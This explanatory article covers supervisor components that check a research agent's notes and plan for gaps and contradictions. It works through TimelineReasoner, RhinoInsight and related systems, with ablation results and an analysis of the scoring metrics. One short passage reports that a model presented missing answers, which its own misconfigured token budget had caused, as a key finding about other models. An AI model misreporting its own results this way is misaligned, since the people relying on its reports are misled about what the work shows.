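# Supervisor agents that check an AI research agent's plan and memory

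## How research agents work and what a supervisor adds

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching, reading and taking notes over many steps. In a long search, an agent that misreads a page early on may build the rest of its work on the mistake, and nothing in the basic design makes it go back. A supervisor is meant to address this weakness. It is a second model call, or a separate model, that checks the agent's notes and plan for gaps and contradictions while the agent is still working, and directs what it searches for next.

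### The research loop

*Deep Research*, a survey of research agents by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides the agents' work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Suppose a user asks who has run the fictional company Orrin Ferries since 2019, who owns it now, and why it ended its night route.

The agent begins by turning the question into a plan, which is a list of sub-questions or next steps, such as listing the chief executives with their dates, tracing the ownership, and finding the reason for ending the route. It then picks one sub-question, writes and runs search queries for it, chooses pages from the results, reads them, and writes a short note on anything that seems relevant. Next, it revises the plan, and may remove a sub-question it can now answer from its notes or add one based on something it read. The agent repeats this until it has enough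 information or reaches the limit of its search budget, and then writes the answer from its notes.

In the survey's formula for writing queries, the queries for a sub-question depend on the whole plan, the sub-question itself and the evidence gathered so far. What the agent has already written down therefore affects what it looks for next.

### Why notes sit outside the context window, and how errors spread

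A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in during one call, and the text from a search that opens hundreds of pages soon exceeds that limit. Agents therefore save notes, events, claims and sources outside the window and load them when they need them. These saved records make up the agent's memory. Another model can also read the memory without going through the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps.

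There is also some evidence that a long chat history holds an agent back. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) studied agents that propose a solution to an open-ended problem, score it and try again. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stalled at very different scores, and considerable extra computing did not close the gaps. The paper's method copies the agent at intervals into several parallel runs, each with the saved workspace but an empty chat, and continues from the run that scores highest. Over 13 long tasks, this beat a single run by 66.0% and the best of several independent runs by 44.4%, in relative terms and for the same computing budget. The agents could evidently continue from what they had saved, but the figures do not isolate the effect of the empty chat, because the method also picks a winner at every round. The tasks also had a score to improve, which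 a question about a ferry company lacks.

When a research agent saves notes, its later steps rely on those summaries and not on the pages behind them. A note can be wrong because the page was out of date, or because the agent misread it, left out the date, or wrote down something the page does not contain. In later steps a false note looks just like a true one, so it affects the next queries. If memory wrongly names Ana Lind as the current chief executive of Orrin Ferries, the agent will search for Lind's statements about the night route, and the results will come mostly from the years when Lind did run the company. The plan can carry errors forward in the same way. Zhang and colleagues call the plans of current models brittle and warn that an invented step can pass its error on to every later step.

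### How far current models fall short

The research group Epoch AI has been giving models tasks that its own staff do and grading the output by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch counts that as failure because it would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a human had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement.

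In one of the failures, an early error carried through to the conclusions. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

Epoch tested newer models in its next round, in November, with much the same result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

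A supervisor could plausibly help with some of this. When an agent settles for its first attempt, an outside check can send it back to search again. A check that compared the pilot's conclusion with its set-up might have caught the problem with the token budget. Choosing the most important finding is harder to fix this way, because it takes a judgment of importance that a list of gaps does not provide. There is also little reason to expect a supervisor to produce original ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gains.

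### Three kinds of defect

Suppose that the agent working on Orrin Ferries has saved four notes.

| Note | What it records | Date of event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Lind became chief executive | March 2019 | Company announcement |
| 2 | Tomas Berg replaced Lind as chief executive | June 2023 | Regional newspaper |
| 3 | Lind, as chief executive, signed an order for two ships | September 2023 | Trade website |
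| 4 | Maren Holdings bought a majority of the shares | | |

The next step in its plan reads: "Find interviews in which chief executive Lind explains the end of the night route."

A *coverage gap* is a part of the question for which memory holds no evidence. Here the gap is the night route, because the agent has no notes on it. To find a gap, the supervisor has to compare the memory with the question, so it will miss gaps in any part of the question it hasn't identified.

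A *temporal contradiction* arises when two stored statements cannot both be true at the same time, or when the agent uses an old fact after a newer one has replaced it. Notes 2 and 3 conflict over who ran the company in September 2023. The plan has the same problem because its next step assumes Lind is still in office. Comparing the notes reveals the conflict, but only new evidence can resolve it, since the newspaper may have reported Berg's appointment months before Berg took over, or the trade website may have used an old title.

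*Missing information* means that memory holds an item but lacks a detail the answer needs. Note 4 has no date or source, so the agent cannot tell whether Maren Holdings is still the owner. This gap is easier to fix than the missing night route, because the agent already has two company names to search for and lacks one detail, whereas for the route it has to start from nothing.

Some errors fit none of these descriptions. If Lind actually took over in March 2018 and the agent copied the wrong year, note 1 would still be complete, answer part of the question, and conflict with nothing else in the table. A supervisor that reads only the notes could not catch the error. It would have to reopen the company's announcement or come across a second account.

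### The supervised loop

Write *q* for the question, *P* for the current plan and *M* for the memory. A supervisor does two things with them:

(*q*, *P*, *M*) → *D*

*D* → *S*, or stop

*D* is a list of defects, and *S* is a search plan that orders the next searches, each of which addresses a defect in *D*. The research agent carries out *S*, which changes the memory and the plan, and the supervisor then inspects both again. TimelineReasoner, for example, applies this kind of loop to a growing timeline of events.

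For Orrin Ferries, *D* would contain the missing information on the night route, the conflict between notes 2 and 3, the blanks in note 4 and the plan's reliance on Lind. A sensible *S* would tell the agent to look for local news about the route without naming any chief executive in the query, and to run separate searches for Berg's first day in office and the date of the share sale. The simplest rule is to stop when *D* is empty, but the loop also needs a limit on rounds or a way to mark a defect as beyond repair. The reason for ending the route may never have been made public, in which case the supervisor would report the same gap every round.

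The split into two steps has a parallel in psychology. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe metacognition, the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking, as a loop between monitoring and control. Monitoring judges how the work is going, and control changes the strategy in response. In a supervised agent, a separate call does the monitoring. Monitoring and control can fail separately. A supervisor may spot the clash over the chief executive but then order a search so vague that it returns the same two pages. It may also report a defect that doesn't exist and use up the agent's budget on it.

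### Orchestrators, self-reflection and final judges

Some papers use "supervisor" for a model that audits nothing. An orchestrator divides work among other agents. In Zhang and colleagues' WebPilot, a strategic planner coordinates specialised sub-agents that explore the web. Such a planner writes *P* and assigns its parts to the sub-agents. It can also be a supervisor in the sense used here, but only if it inspects what they return and draws up *D*.

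Self-reflection means that the agent reviews its own work with no diagnosis from outside. It costs less to run than a supervisor and sometimes works. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which prompting a model to reflect notably improved its results on reasoning tasks. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models hallucinated with high confidence and reinforced their errors through flawed reflection. Epoch's observation that models prefer their own output to better human work is another reason for caution. However, supervision can differ less from self-reflection than the definitions suggest. A supervisor that runs on the same backbone (the underlying language model) as the agent has a new prompt but probably misses many of the same errors. Experiments on the agent Open Deep Research have directly compared outside feedback with self-reflection.

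A final judge grades only the finished report. By then the searching is over, so the judge can reject the report but not repair it. It also does not see how the agent produced the report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used an automated reviewer to assess papers produced by AI agents, and concluded that this reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Peer review that also examined the artifacts behind the papers revealed three failure modes. This supports checking the working material, although the study did not test whether checking it earlier would have helped.

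### GAIA and ablations

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a common test bed for agents. Its 466 questions are designed to be simple for people but to require reasoning, web browsing and tool use from an AI assistant. There are three levels of difficulty. According to *AIOS* (2024), the easiest questions take at most five steps and the hardest take long sequences with varied tools. Each question has one correct answer, and *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on a system tested on GAIA, follows the usual practice of counting only exact matches. This makes scoring easy and objective, but the score doesn't show which defects a supervisor caught along the way or whether the agent reached the right answer from bad notes.

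Researchers usually measure what a supervisor contributes with an ablation, in which they remove the supervisor, run the system again and compare the scores. Suppose a system answers 60% of GAIA questions with its supervisor and 54% without it. The six-point difference is an estimate of what the supervisor adds to that system, with that backbone, on those questions, and it may not carry over to another system. If the agent also reflects on its own work, for instance, that reflection may make up for part of the loss, and the ablation will then understate what the supervisor would add to an agent that doesn't reflect.

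A six-point difference may also be due to chance. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that the same agent can get the same GAIA question right in one run and wrong in the next, because it searches the live web and chains many steps together. Many teams use the 165 questions whose answers are public. A score of 60% on those questions has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and the difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of about 5.4 points. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, as do repeated runs, but a six-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

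The backbone model and its settings also have to stay fixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GAIA results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% in one agent system and 64.2% in the same system on the model's "High" setting. That 7.8-point difference is larger than many added components could produce.

Even a reliable difference between scores with and without the supervisor doesn't show why the supervisor helped. A supervised agent makes more model calls and usually runs more searches, and the extra searches may raise the score even without a diagnosis of defects. Removing the supervisor removes both the diagnosis and the extra work. To separate their effects, an experiment needs a third version of the agent that runs the same number of extra searches but chooses them without seeing a list of defects.

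## TimelineReasoner: a supervisor that checks a growing timeline

In timeline summarization, a system receives a news topic and has to list the main events in order, each with a date and a short description. The task is a good example of supervision because the agent's memory and its finished answer are both lists of dated events, in nearly the same form. The closed-domain version supplies a fixed set of articles, while in the open-domain version the system has to find its own on the web and cannot know in advance which events it is missing. *TimelineReasoner* (Zhang, Li and Dou, 2026) presents a system for both versions. After each change to the timeline, a component called the Supervisor checks the draft and orders further searches if it finds something lacking.

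The main system to compare with TimelineReasoner is the earlier CHRONOS, described in *Unfolding the Headline* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In CHRONOS, a language model reads the first search results on a topic and writes questions that those results cannot answer. It breaks each question into two or three short queries, searches again, and writes a separate timeline for each round. A last step merges these timelines and keeps the most important events. Like TimelineReasoner, CHRONOS looks for gaps, but it looks in the articles, and it has no single draft to inspect until the end. Its scores rose over the first rounds of questions and then fell. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of merging so many articles into one coherent timeline. TimelineReasoner avoids the final merge by revising one timeline throughout.

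### How the timeline grows

TimelineReasoner runs on a large reasoning model (LRM), a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It keeps two memories. The global event memory, ξ, is a rough overview of the whole story that includes, for each event, a date, a short description and the people or organisations involved. The timeline memory, *M*, is the draft of the answer.

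Work begins with the Event Scraper, which searches for the user's query *q*, retrieves 20 documents and cuts them into chunks. A second language model reads each chunk and extracts dates with brief descriptions. From this metadata, *m*, and a set of instructions, *I*, the reasoning model writes the first overview:

*m* = EventScraper(*q*)

ξ₀ = LRM(*I*, *m*)

Whenever a later search brings in new metadata, the model rewrites the overview:

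ξₜ = LRM(ξₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ)

The system then turns to details. The main agent reads the overview alongside the draft timeline and picks out a few gaps, such as a missing event, a vague date or a thin description. It writes queries for those gaps, and the Event Scraper runs them. From the results the agent writes a sub-timeline, *T*ₖ, which covers only the stretch it has just researched. The Timeline Updater merges the sub-timeline into the draft:

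*M*ₖ = TimelineUpdater(*M*ₖ₋₁, *T*ₖ, ξ)

The sub-timeline is a precaution, since a mistake in a short piece is less likely to spread than one the agent makes while rewriting the entire timeline. Its protection is limited because the Timeline Updater is also a call to the reasoning model, and no program code ensures that the merge keeps old events or that a new date replaces the right one.

After each merge the Supervisor inspects the draft and writes a search plan:

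plan = LRM(*I*, *M*)

The plan goes into the main agent's chain of reasoning, and the agent resumes searching. If the Supervisor finds nothing to fix, the process ends. The Supervisor inspects the memory but not a list of sub-questions, because TimelineReasoner doesn't keep one. The Supervisor also writes the search plan directly from the draft, without first listing defects that a researcher could mark right or wrong.

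### The three checks

To check *semantic completeness*, the Supervisor judges whether each event has enough detail and orders a search where it does not. To check *coverage consistency*, it compares the timeline with the global event memory to find events missing from the timeline. To check *temporal density*, it looks for stretches with few entries and places where entries bunch together, and orders searches to fill the sparse stretches.

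The coverage check compares the timeline with the global memory, but the formula for the Supervisor supplies only the timeline. The formula may be shorthand, since Zhang, Li and Dou write elsewhere that the global memory guides the Supervisor as well as the main agent, and the prompt could include it. Someone who rebuilt the system from the formula alone would get a weaker check, because the model could judge coverage only by what it learned about the topic in training. That might be enough for the history of Apple, but not for last month's news.

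Even with both memories, the check can only find events that the Event Scraper has already picked up. An event that every search so far has missed is absent from both the overview and the timeline, so comparing them won't reveal it. Only the density check has much chance of revealing such an event, and it relies on the event leaving an empty stretch of time.

That inference is shaky, because real events are not evenly spaced. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R2A-TLS*, measured the intervals between entries in six news timelines. In a timeline of a banking crisis, the entries were 2.3 days apart on average. One gap in a timeline about the NBA, the American basketball league, lasted 6,877 days, or nearly 19 years. In five of the six timelines, the standard deviation of the intervals was larger than their mean. Their system, also named R2A-TLS, therefore looks for breaks in the chain of causes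 rather than long gaps in time. For example, one timeline records that the FBI began to assess in November 2022 whether someone had mishandled classified documents, and in the next entry, from January 2023, President Biden addressed the matter. Something probably happened in between to make the matter public, so the system searches for it.

The second mismatch is that none of the three checks tests directly for temporal inconsistencies, which Zhang, Li and Dou list among the things that the Supervisor monitors. A timeline could contain two entries that contradict each other and still pass. If the entries are close together, the density check might flag them as a cluster, but it would not tell the agent that they conflict. A general instruction to look for inconsistencies may still lead the model to notice some.

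The Timeline Updater is mainly responsible for reconciling events, and it must keep the draft timeline consistent with the global event memory. This rule helps when the memory is right, but if the memory holds a wrong date, it could lead the Updater to replace a correct date in the draft.

Two newer timeline systems handle such matters in separate steps. In *Agent Newsroom* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), several agents draft events independently, and an adjudication round then reconciles the drafts. *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026) works from fixed documents, using one stage to date events and another to group mentions of the same event across articles. The dating stage considers verb tense, time expressions and the article's date. Once two mentions are grouped, a clash between their dates should be easy to spot. However, the grouping stage also uses the dates to decide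 whether two mentions match, so a badly misdated mention may end up as a separate event and the clash would be missed.

### One pass on Apple's product announcements

Zhang, Li and Dou illustrate their system with the query "Apple's pivotal product announcements". The Event Scraper extracts dated items from the articles it finds, such as the unveiling of the Macintosh on 24 January 1984 and the introduction of the iPod on 10 November 2001. The reasoning model writes these items up as the global event memory and briefly explains why each event mattered.

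The main agent then reviews the overview and decides what it needs to confirm. It starts with the announcement date of the Mac Studio desktop computer with an M2 Ultra chip, and searches for "Apple Mac Studio M2 Ultra release date". The Event Scraper returns dated evidence, the agent writes a sub-timeline, and the Timeline Updater merges it into the draft. The main agent found this gap without help from the Supervisor.

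The Supervisor then inspects the draft. Its output appears in the main agent's reasoning, worded as if the agent were reconsidering: "Wait, I think the current timeline is not comprehensive enough." A search plan follows, but the published example omits its contents.

Suppose the draft now has four entries: the Macintosh in 1984, the iPod in 2001, the iPhone in January 2007 and the Mac Studio in June 2023. Suppose also that the global event memory contains the Apple Watch, which the draft lacks. The three checks could then lead to a plan like this one.

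| Check | Defect | Search in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic completeness | The iPhone entry reads only "Apple unveiled the iPhone" | What Apple presented in January 2007 |
| Coverage consistency | The Apple Watch is in the overview but not in the timeline | When Apple announced the Apple Watch, and what it could do |
| Temporal density | No entries between 1984 and 2001 | Apple announcements from 1985 to 2000 |
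| Temporal density | No entries between 2007 and 2023 | Apple announcements from 2008 to 2022 |

Wu and colleagues print a journalist's timeline of the greatest Apple announcements, which can serve as an answer key. The search for 2008 to 2022 would be worthwhile, since the journalist lists the iPad, the Apple Watch and the AirPods in those years. The search for 1985 to 2000 would find nothing on the journalist's timeline, which goes straight from the Macintosh to the iPod. The two gaps are about equally long, so the Supervisor cannot tell from their length which one is missing an event.

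The iPod entry would pass all three checks because it has a description, appears in both memories and leaves no gap in the timeline. But its date is wrong. Apple introduced the iPod on 23 October 2001 (Apple, 2001), and 10 November was the day it went on sale. As with the miscopied year in the Orrin Ferries example, a supervisor would have to check the source to catch the error.

The Mac Studio query could lead to the same mistake, because the agent needs the announcement date but searches for the release date. Apple (2023) announced the computer on 5 June 2023 and said deliveries would begin on 13 June. CHRONOS made this mistake with the iPad, using its release date of 3 April 2010, while the journalist's timeline uses the date of its unveiling, 27 January.

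### What the scores measure

The main test set for both systems is Open-TLS, which Wu and colleagues assembled from 50 timelines written by professional journalists. The average timeline has 23 dates and spans more than eleven years. Half of the topics are political, and the rest cover society, economics, sport and technology.

Date F1 compares the dates in a generated timeline with those in the journalist's. It combines precision, the share of generated dates that are in the reference, with recall, the share of reference dates that the system found:

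Date F1 = 2 × matching dates / (generated dates + reference dates)

In the Apple example, two rounds of CHRONOS produce six dates, and the reference has seven. Five match, so the score is 10/13, or 0.77. If CHRONOS had put the iPod on 10 November 2001, which is 18 days off, only four would match and the score would drop to 0.62. It would drop by the same amount if the date were 18 years off.

The score also does not account for what happened on each date. One of the five matches is 7 September 2016, for which CHRONOS describes the iPhone 7 and the journalist describes the AirPods. The reference is also sometimes wrong. It puts the unveiling of the Vision Pro headset in June 2024, a year too late, so a system with the correct date would lose points.

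ROUGE scores compare wording. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Timeline research uses three versions, which Martschat and Markert (2017), in *Improving ROUGE for Timeline Summarization*, define and test:

- Concat joins all the descriptions into one text and ignores the dates.
- Agree compares descriptions only where the dates match exactly.
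- Align pairs up entries that are close in time and, in some variants, similar in wording. It multiplies the overlap of each pair by 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of days between them.

Under Align, an iPod entry dated 18 days late would keep 1/19 of its credit, or about 5%.

Martschat and Markert tested the versions by moving every date in journalists' timelines by one day and comparing the result with the original. Concat still scored a perfect 1, while Agree fell to 0.11 and an Align variant that accounts for wording fell to 0.50. They left it to later work to check whether any of these scores track human judgement.

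These measures can show whether a system found more of the journalist's dates and described the events in similar words. They do not count contradictions or compare entries with their sources. If the Supervisor did resolve inconsistencies, the scores would improve only where that brought the timeline closer to the reference.

### Results against CHRONOS

Zhang, Li and Dou ran both systems on Open-TLS with three backbone models. TimelineReasoner uses QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, by default. Qwen2.5-72B is a larger model not trained for reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is a later model with strong reasoning. R-1 stands for ROUGE-1.

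| Backbone | CHRONOS, Date F1 | TimelineReasoner, Date F1 | CHRONOS, Align R-1 | TimelineReasoner, Align R-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.303 | 0.376 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.332 | 0.240 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.351 | 0.410 | 0.104 | 0.149 |

With QwQ-32B, TimelineReasoner beat CHRONOS on every measure, and it also beat the best CHRONOS result with Qwen2.5-72B. All the systems used Google results through the same interface, and Zhang, Li and Dou state that every method retrieved the same number of documents. The totals may not have been equal, however, because TimelineReasoner retrieves 20 documents per query and makes more or fewer queries depending on the gaps it finds.

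TimelineReasoner's lead looks smaller next to scores from other papers. Wu and colleagues, using Bing and Qwen2.5-72B, reported an Align ROUGE-1 score of 0.125 for CHRONOS, slightly above TimelineReasoner's 0.123. Their CHRONOS results are also higher on four of the other five ROUGE metrics, but TimelineReasoner still leads on Date F1, 0.376 to 0.324. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different search engines and Wu and colleagues reported scores from the best round of questioning.

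R2A-TLS is a closer rival, but Zhang, Li and Dou did not include it in their comparison. Bao and colleagues reported that R2A-TLS, using Qwen2.5-72B and Google search, reached a Date F1 of 0.375 and an Align ROUGE-1 of 0.153. This matches TimelineReasoner on dates and exceeds it on descriptions, without a reasoning model. R2A-TLS first filters articles for relevance and new information. It then looks for breaks in the causal chain to find missing dates, and uses FrameNet, a database that lists the elements a given type of event should have, to find missing details.

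On fixed collections of articles, TimelineReasoner's results depend on the collection. With QwQ-32B, it reached a Date F1 of 0.351 on the Crisis dataset, where CHRONOS scored 0.291. On the T17 dataset it scored 0.545, just below the 0.550 of EGC, an older method that compresses a graph of events. Zhang, Li and Dou acknowledge that their approach helps less when the articles repeat one another and the events are clearly defined. A fixed collection also limits what the agent can find when the supervisor sends it to search.

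### What the Supervisor adds

The comparison with CHRONOS tests the whole system. The evidence for the Supervisor itself comes from an ablation on Open-TLS with QwQ-32B, in which Zhang, Li and Dou removed one component at a time.

| Version | Date F1 | Align R-1 | Concat R-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.376 | 0.123 | 0.363 |
| Without the Supervisor | 0.360 | 0.111 | 0.338 |
| Without the Timeline Updater | 0.339 | 0.094 | 0.318 |
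| Without updates to global event memory | 0.338 | 0.095 | 0.330 |
| Without global event memory | 0.154 | 0.045 | 0.298 |

Removing the Supervisor lowered every score, but it hurt performance the least of the four removals. Date F1 fell by 0.016, about a fifth of TimelineReasoner's lead over CHRONOS with the same backbone. If a generated timeline has 23 dates, the average for a reference timeline, that drop amounts to roughly one fewer correct date in every three timelines. The relative loss was larger for descriptions, at about 10% for Align ROUGE-1.

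The scores are averages of three runs, but the paper does not report how much the runs varied. With 50 topics, much of a 0.016 difference could be due to chance. All seven scores moved in the same direction, but this is only slightly reassuring because they all come from the same timelines and tend to rise and fall together.

The effect is small partly because the main agent already compares the overview with the draft and searches for gaps before the Supervisor is involved. Bao and colleagues' ablation of R2A-TLS comes closer to removing gap detection altogether. When they removed both completion steps, Date F1 fell from 0.375 to 0.278. When they removed only the search for missing dates, it fell to 0.309. These losses are much larger, but removing both steps also removes the system's entire second stage of searching.

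The global event memory matters far more than the Supervisor. Without the memory, but with the Supervisor still in place, TimelineReasoner did worse on dates than the simplest baseline, which searches once, writes the timeline in a single pass and scored 0.182 with the same backbone. This makes sense if the coverage check depends on the overview, because without one the Supervisor has nothing to compare the draft with. The two middle rows of the table also suggest that keeping the memory in order matters more than checking it.

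Like other ablations that remove the supervisor, this one cannot separate the effect of better-aimed searches from the effect of more searches, because it also removes the prompting to continue when the agent might have stopped. Zhang, Li and Dou credit the plan with focusing the search and avoiding unnecessary computation, but they do not report how many searches each version ran.

The plan arrives after the word "Wait", and that push alone might have an effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added the word whenever a reasoning model tried to end its reasoning. The model often went back and corrected itself, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%. But in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" sometimes improved performance, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference. Both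 papers studied reasoning without search, so they show only that an interruption with no diagnosis can change a result.

Another baseline gives weak evidence that the Supervisor helps. It searches for five rounds, adjusting the query to the current timeline each time and updating the timeline as it goes. With QwQ-32B, it reached a Date F1 of 0.189, compared with 0.182 for a single search, so repeated searching alone did little to improve dates. But this baseline also lacks the global event memory, without which TimelineReasoner does badly, so it does not show how TimelineReasoner would perform with untargeted searches.

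A control with as many searches but no inspection of the draft would help show whether the inspection itself makes a difference. The control agent should also receive the sentence about the timeline not being comprehensive, so that both versions get the same prompting.

### Backbones, documents and tokens

TimelineReasoner depends heavily on its backbone. With Qwen2.5-72B, its Date F1 is 0.240, well below the 0.332 that CHRONOS reached on the same model. Zhang, Li and Dou conclude that their design makes good use of a model's reasoning ability, and the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 support them. But the extra steps can do harm when the model handles them badly. A poor merge damages the draft, and the Supervisor then plans from it. The experiment changed the backbone for every component at once, so it does not show which one failed.

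Reasoning models do not help every system that looks for gaps. Bao and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, in R2A-TLS and got a Date F1 of 0.325, compared with 0.375 for Qwen2.5-72B. They put Gemini's cost at around two dollars per timeline, ten times Qwen's.

These backbones date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models are available by late 2026. A stronger main agent might leave fewer gaps for a supervisor to find, but a stronger supervisor might notice problems that QwQ-32B misses, such as the date of the iPod. The switch to DeepSeek-V3.2 gives little evidence either way, because TimelineReasoner's lead over CHRONOS shrank on Date F1, from 0.073 to 0.059, but grew on Align ROUGE-1. Zhang, Li and Dou ran the ablation only with QwQ-32B, so it is unknown how much of the gain would come from the Supervisor with a better model.

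Retrieving more documents does not make up for a weak backbone model. When Zhang, Li and Dou varied the number of documents per search in the detailed stage, Date F1 was 0.335 with 10 documents, 0.376 with 20, 0.353 with 30 and 0.351 with 40. Align ROUGE-1 fell from 0.123 at 20 documents to 0.097 at 40. In the first stage, which builds the overview, 30 documents gave practically the same Date F1 as 20 but worse descriptions. The researchers attribute the worse results to noise and conflicting reports, which distract the reasoning model. If they are right, a supervisor that checked for contradictions might let the system benefit from more documents, while one that only ordered more searches would add to the conflicting material.

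The extra steps also use more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On fixed collections, TimelineReasoner used about 0.9 million tokens, nearly 30% more than the roughly 0.7 million CHRONOS used. LLM-TLS, an older system that goes through the collection article by article, used about 47 million. TimelineReasoner's total covers every component, so we can't tell from it how many tokens the Supervisor's own calls and the searches it orders add. The Supervisor's share could well be larger on the open web, where it has more to look for.

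## Checking coverage against a written list, and deciding when to stop

TimelineReasoner's coverage check cannot reveal an event that every search has missed. A supervisor can compare the memory with a list of requirements taken from the question, which does not depend on what the searches found. For Orrin Ferries, the list would include the chief executives since 2019 with their dates, the current owner, and the reason for ending the night route. The last item stays empty until the agent finds evidence for it, however many pages the agent has read about ship orders.

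Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, turn such a list into a coverage score. Each requirement gets a weight *w* of 1 if the evidence covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it doesn't cover it at all. The score is the average over the *n* requirements:

Coverage = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

Given the agent's four notes on Orrin Ferries, the executives would get 0.5 because the notes conflict over who was in charge in September 2023, and the owner would get 0.5 because the share sale has no date. The night route would get 0, so coverage would be one third.

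The arithmetic is simple, but a language model assigns the weights, and it may accept evidence that doesn't fit. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with no supervisor that made this mistake. It had to name a state's bird from clues that included population growth of 2.1% and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The correct state was Idaho, but the agent took the border clue to allow a foreign state, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted every remaining clue to fit.

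### RhinoInsight: a checklist before the search, an audit after it

*RhinoInsight* (Lei, Si et al., 2025) presents a research system with two control modules. One, the Verifiable Checklist Module, runs before the first search. A model drafts a list of checks and a rough outline from the question alone. A critic, either a person or another model, then finds checks that are too vague to test and settles their scope, definitions and what would count as meeting them. The critic also attaches each check to a section of the outline and ranks the checks by importance. For example, "Who owns Orrin Ferries?" might become "Name the current majority owner, with the date of purchase and a source". A planner turns the revised checklist into a detailed outline, which guides the searches.

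The Evidence Audit Module breaks search results into units of evidence, each with a source, a timestamp and a confidence rating. It stores these in memory and updates the outline to match. When the system writes the report, a critic ranks the stored evidence by relevance, quality, timeliness and consistency, and links the best items to specific passages. The note on Maren Holdings would stand out under this scheme because its source and date are blank. But the ranking may hide a conflict if the critic simply picks one of two sources that disagree.

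Only part of this is supervision in the sense used here. The first critic runs before the system has any memory to inspect, and the second runs after the search ends. In between, the system compares new evidence with the outline and can search again for sections that lack support. It uses the outline and the memory to decide whether to stop, but Lei and colleagues don't define the rule for that decision in their description of the method.

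The modules were tested on DeepConsult, a set of business research tasks, and on 103 text-only questions from GAIA. In DeepConsult, a judge compares each report with one by OpenAI Deep Research, and an average score of 5 means the judge rated the two systems equally.

| Version | DeepConsult wins | DeepConsult losses | DeepConsult average score | GAIA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 18.1% | 76.0% | 3.65 | 60 of 103 |
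| Checklist only | 30.1% | 39.0% | 5.31 | 65 of 103 |
| Evidence audit only | 31.2% | 28.9% | 5.45 | 66 of 103 |
| Both modules | 68.5% | 20.5% | 6.82 | 71 of 103 |

The two modules probably do different jobs, since their separate gains roughly add up. On GAIA, the checklist adds five correct answers, the audit adds six and the two together add eleven. On DeepConsult, the gain in average score from using both is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Only the jump in wins, where the two together turn many ties into wins, suggests that they strengthen each other.

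The DeepConsult gains are large. On GAIA, a difference of five or six questions could easily be due to chance. Even the full gain of 10.7 points has a standard error of about 6.7 points if the runs are independent. Neither test shows how many gaps the checklist revealed, or whether the gain came from checking the list during the search or just from starting with a better plan.

### Criteria for finishing each step

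*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that uses its list more during the search. Its main task is to prepare "win-cards", briefings for salespeople about to meet a customer. The system first writes an outline that breaks each topic into sub-questions. It then checks the outline for missing fields and unclear or underspecified questions, a step called outline reflection. It does both steps without searching, because early results could bias the outline towards whatever is easy to find.

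A planner groups the sub-questions into research steps and records which steps need results from others. For example, the system can look for the customer's data problems and the relevant product features at the same time, but it must finish both before matching features to problems. An agent carrying out a step receives only the earlier results it needs. After each batch of steps, the system compares the findings with the outline and can add or change steps where coverage is thin. After a fixed number of these checks, it freezes the plan and can't add steps for gaps that appear later.

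Before it begins, each agent also writes its own criteria for finishing. In one example, about Japan's elderly population, the agent has to find the number of people aged 65 and over in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, their share of the population, and the rate of change in each decade. It must use figures from three named institutions and note any disagreement between them. TimelineReasoner's three checks don't include a check for contradictions. The criteria can also be too strict. The ones in this example exclude academic papers and news reports, even if one explains why the official figures differ.

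Choubey and colleagues ran the system on ten customer accounts and scored each win-card against 124 questions, from 1 (no answer) to 5 (complete and ready to use). Using GPT-4.1 and only public web search, the system averaged 3.99, compared with 3.53 for OpenAI's research agent and 3.51 for Google's. Access to internal company data raised its score to 4.31. This measure suits a system that works from lists, since it grades reports against one.

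The ablation used the version with internal data.

| Version | Coverage (1 to 5) | Answers scoring 4 or 5 | Search calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.31 | 82.1% | 417 | 47 |
| Steps in sequence, without the dependency plan | 4.10 | 76.4% | 480 | 222 |
| Without criteria for finishing | 4.02 | 73.7% | 288 | 43 |
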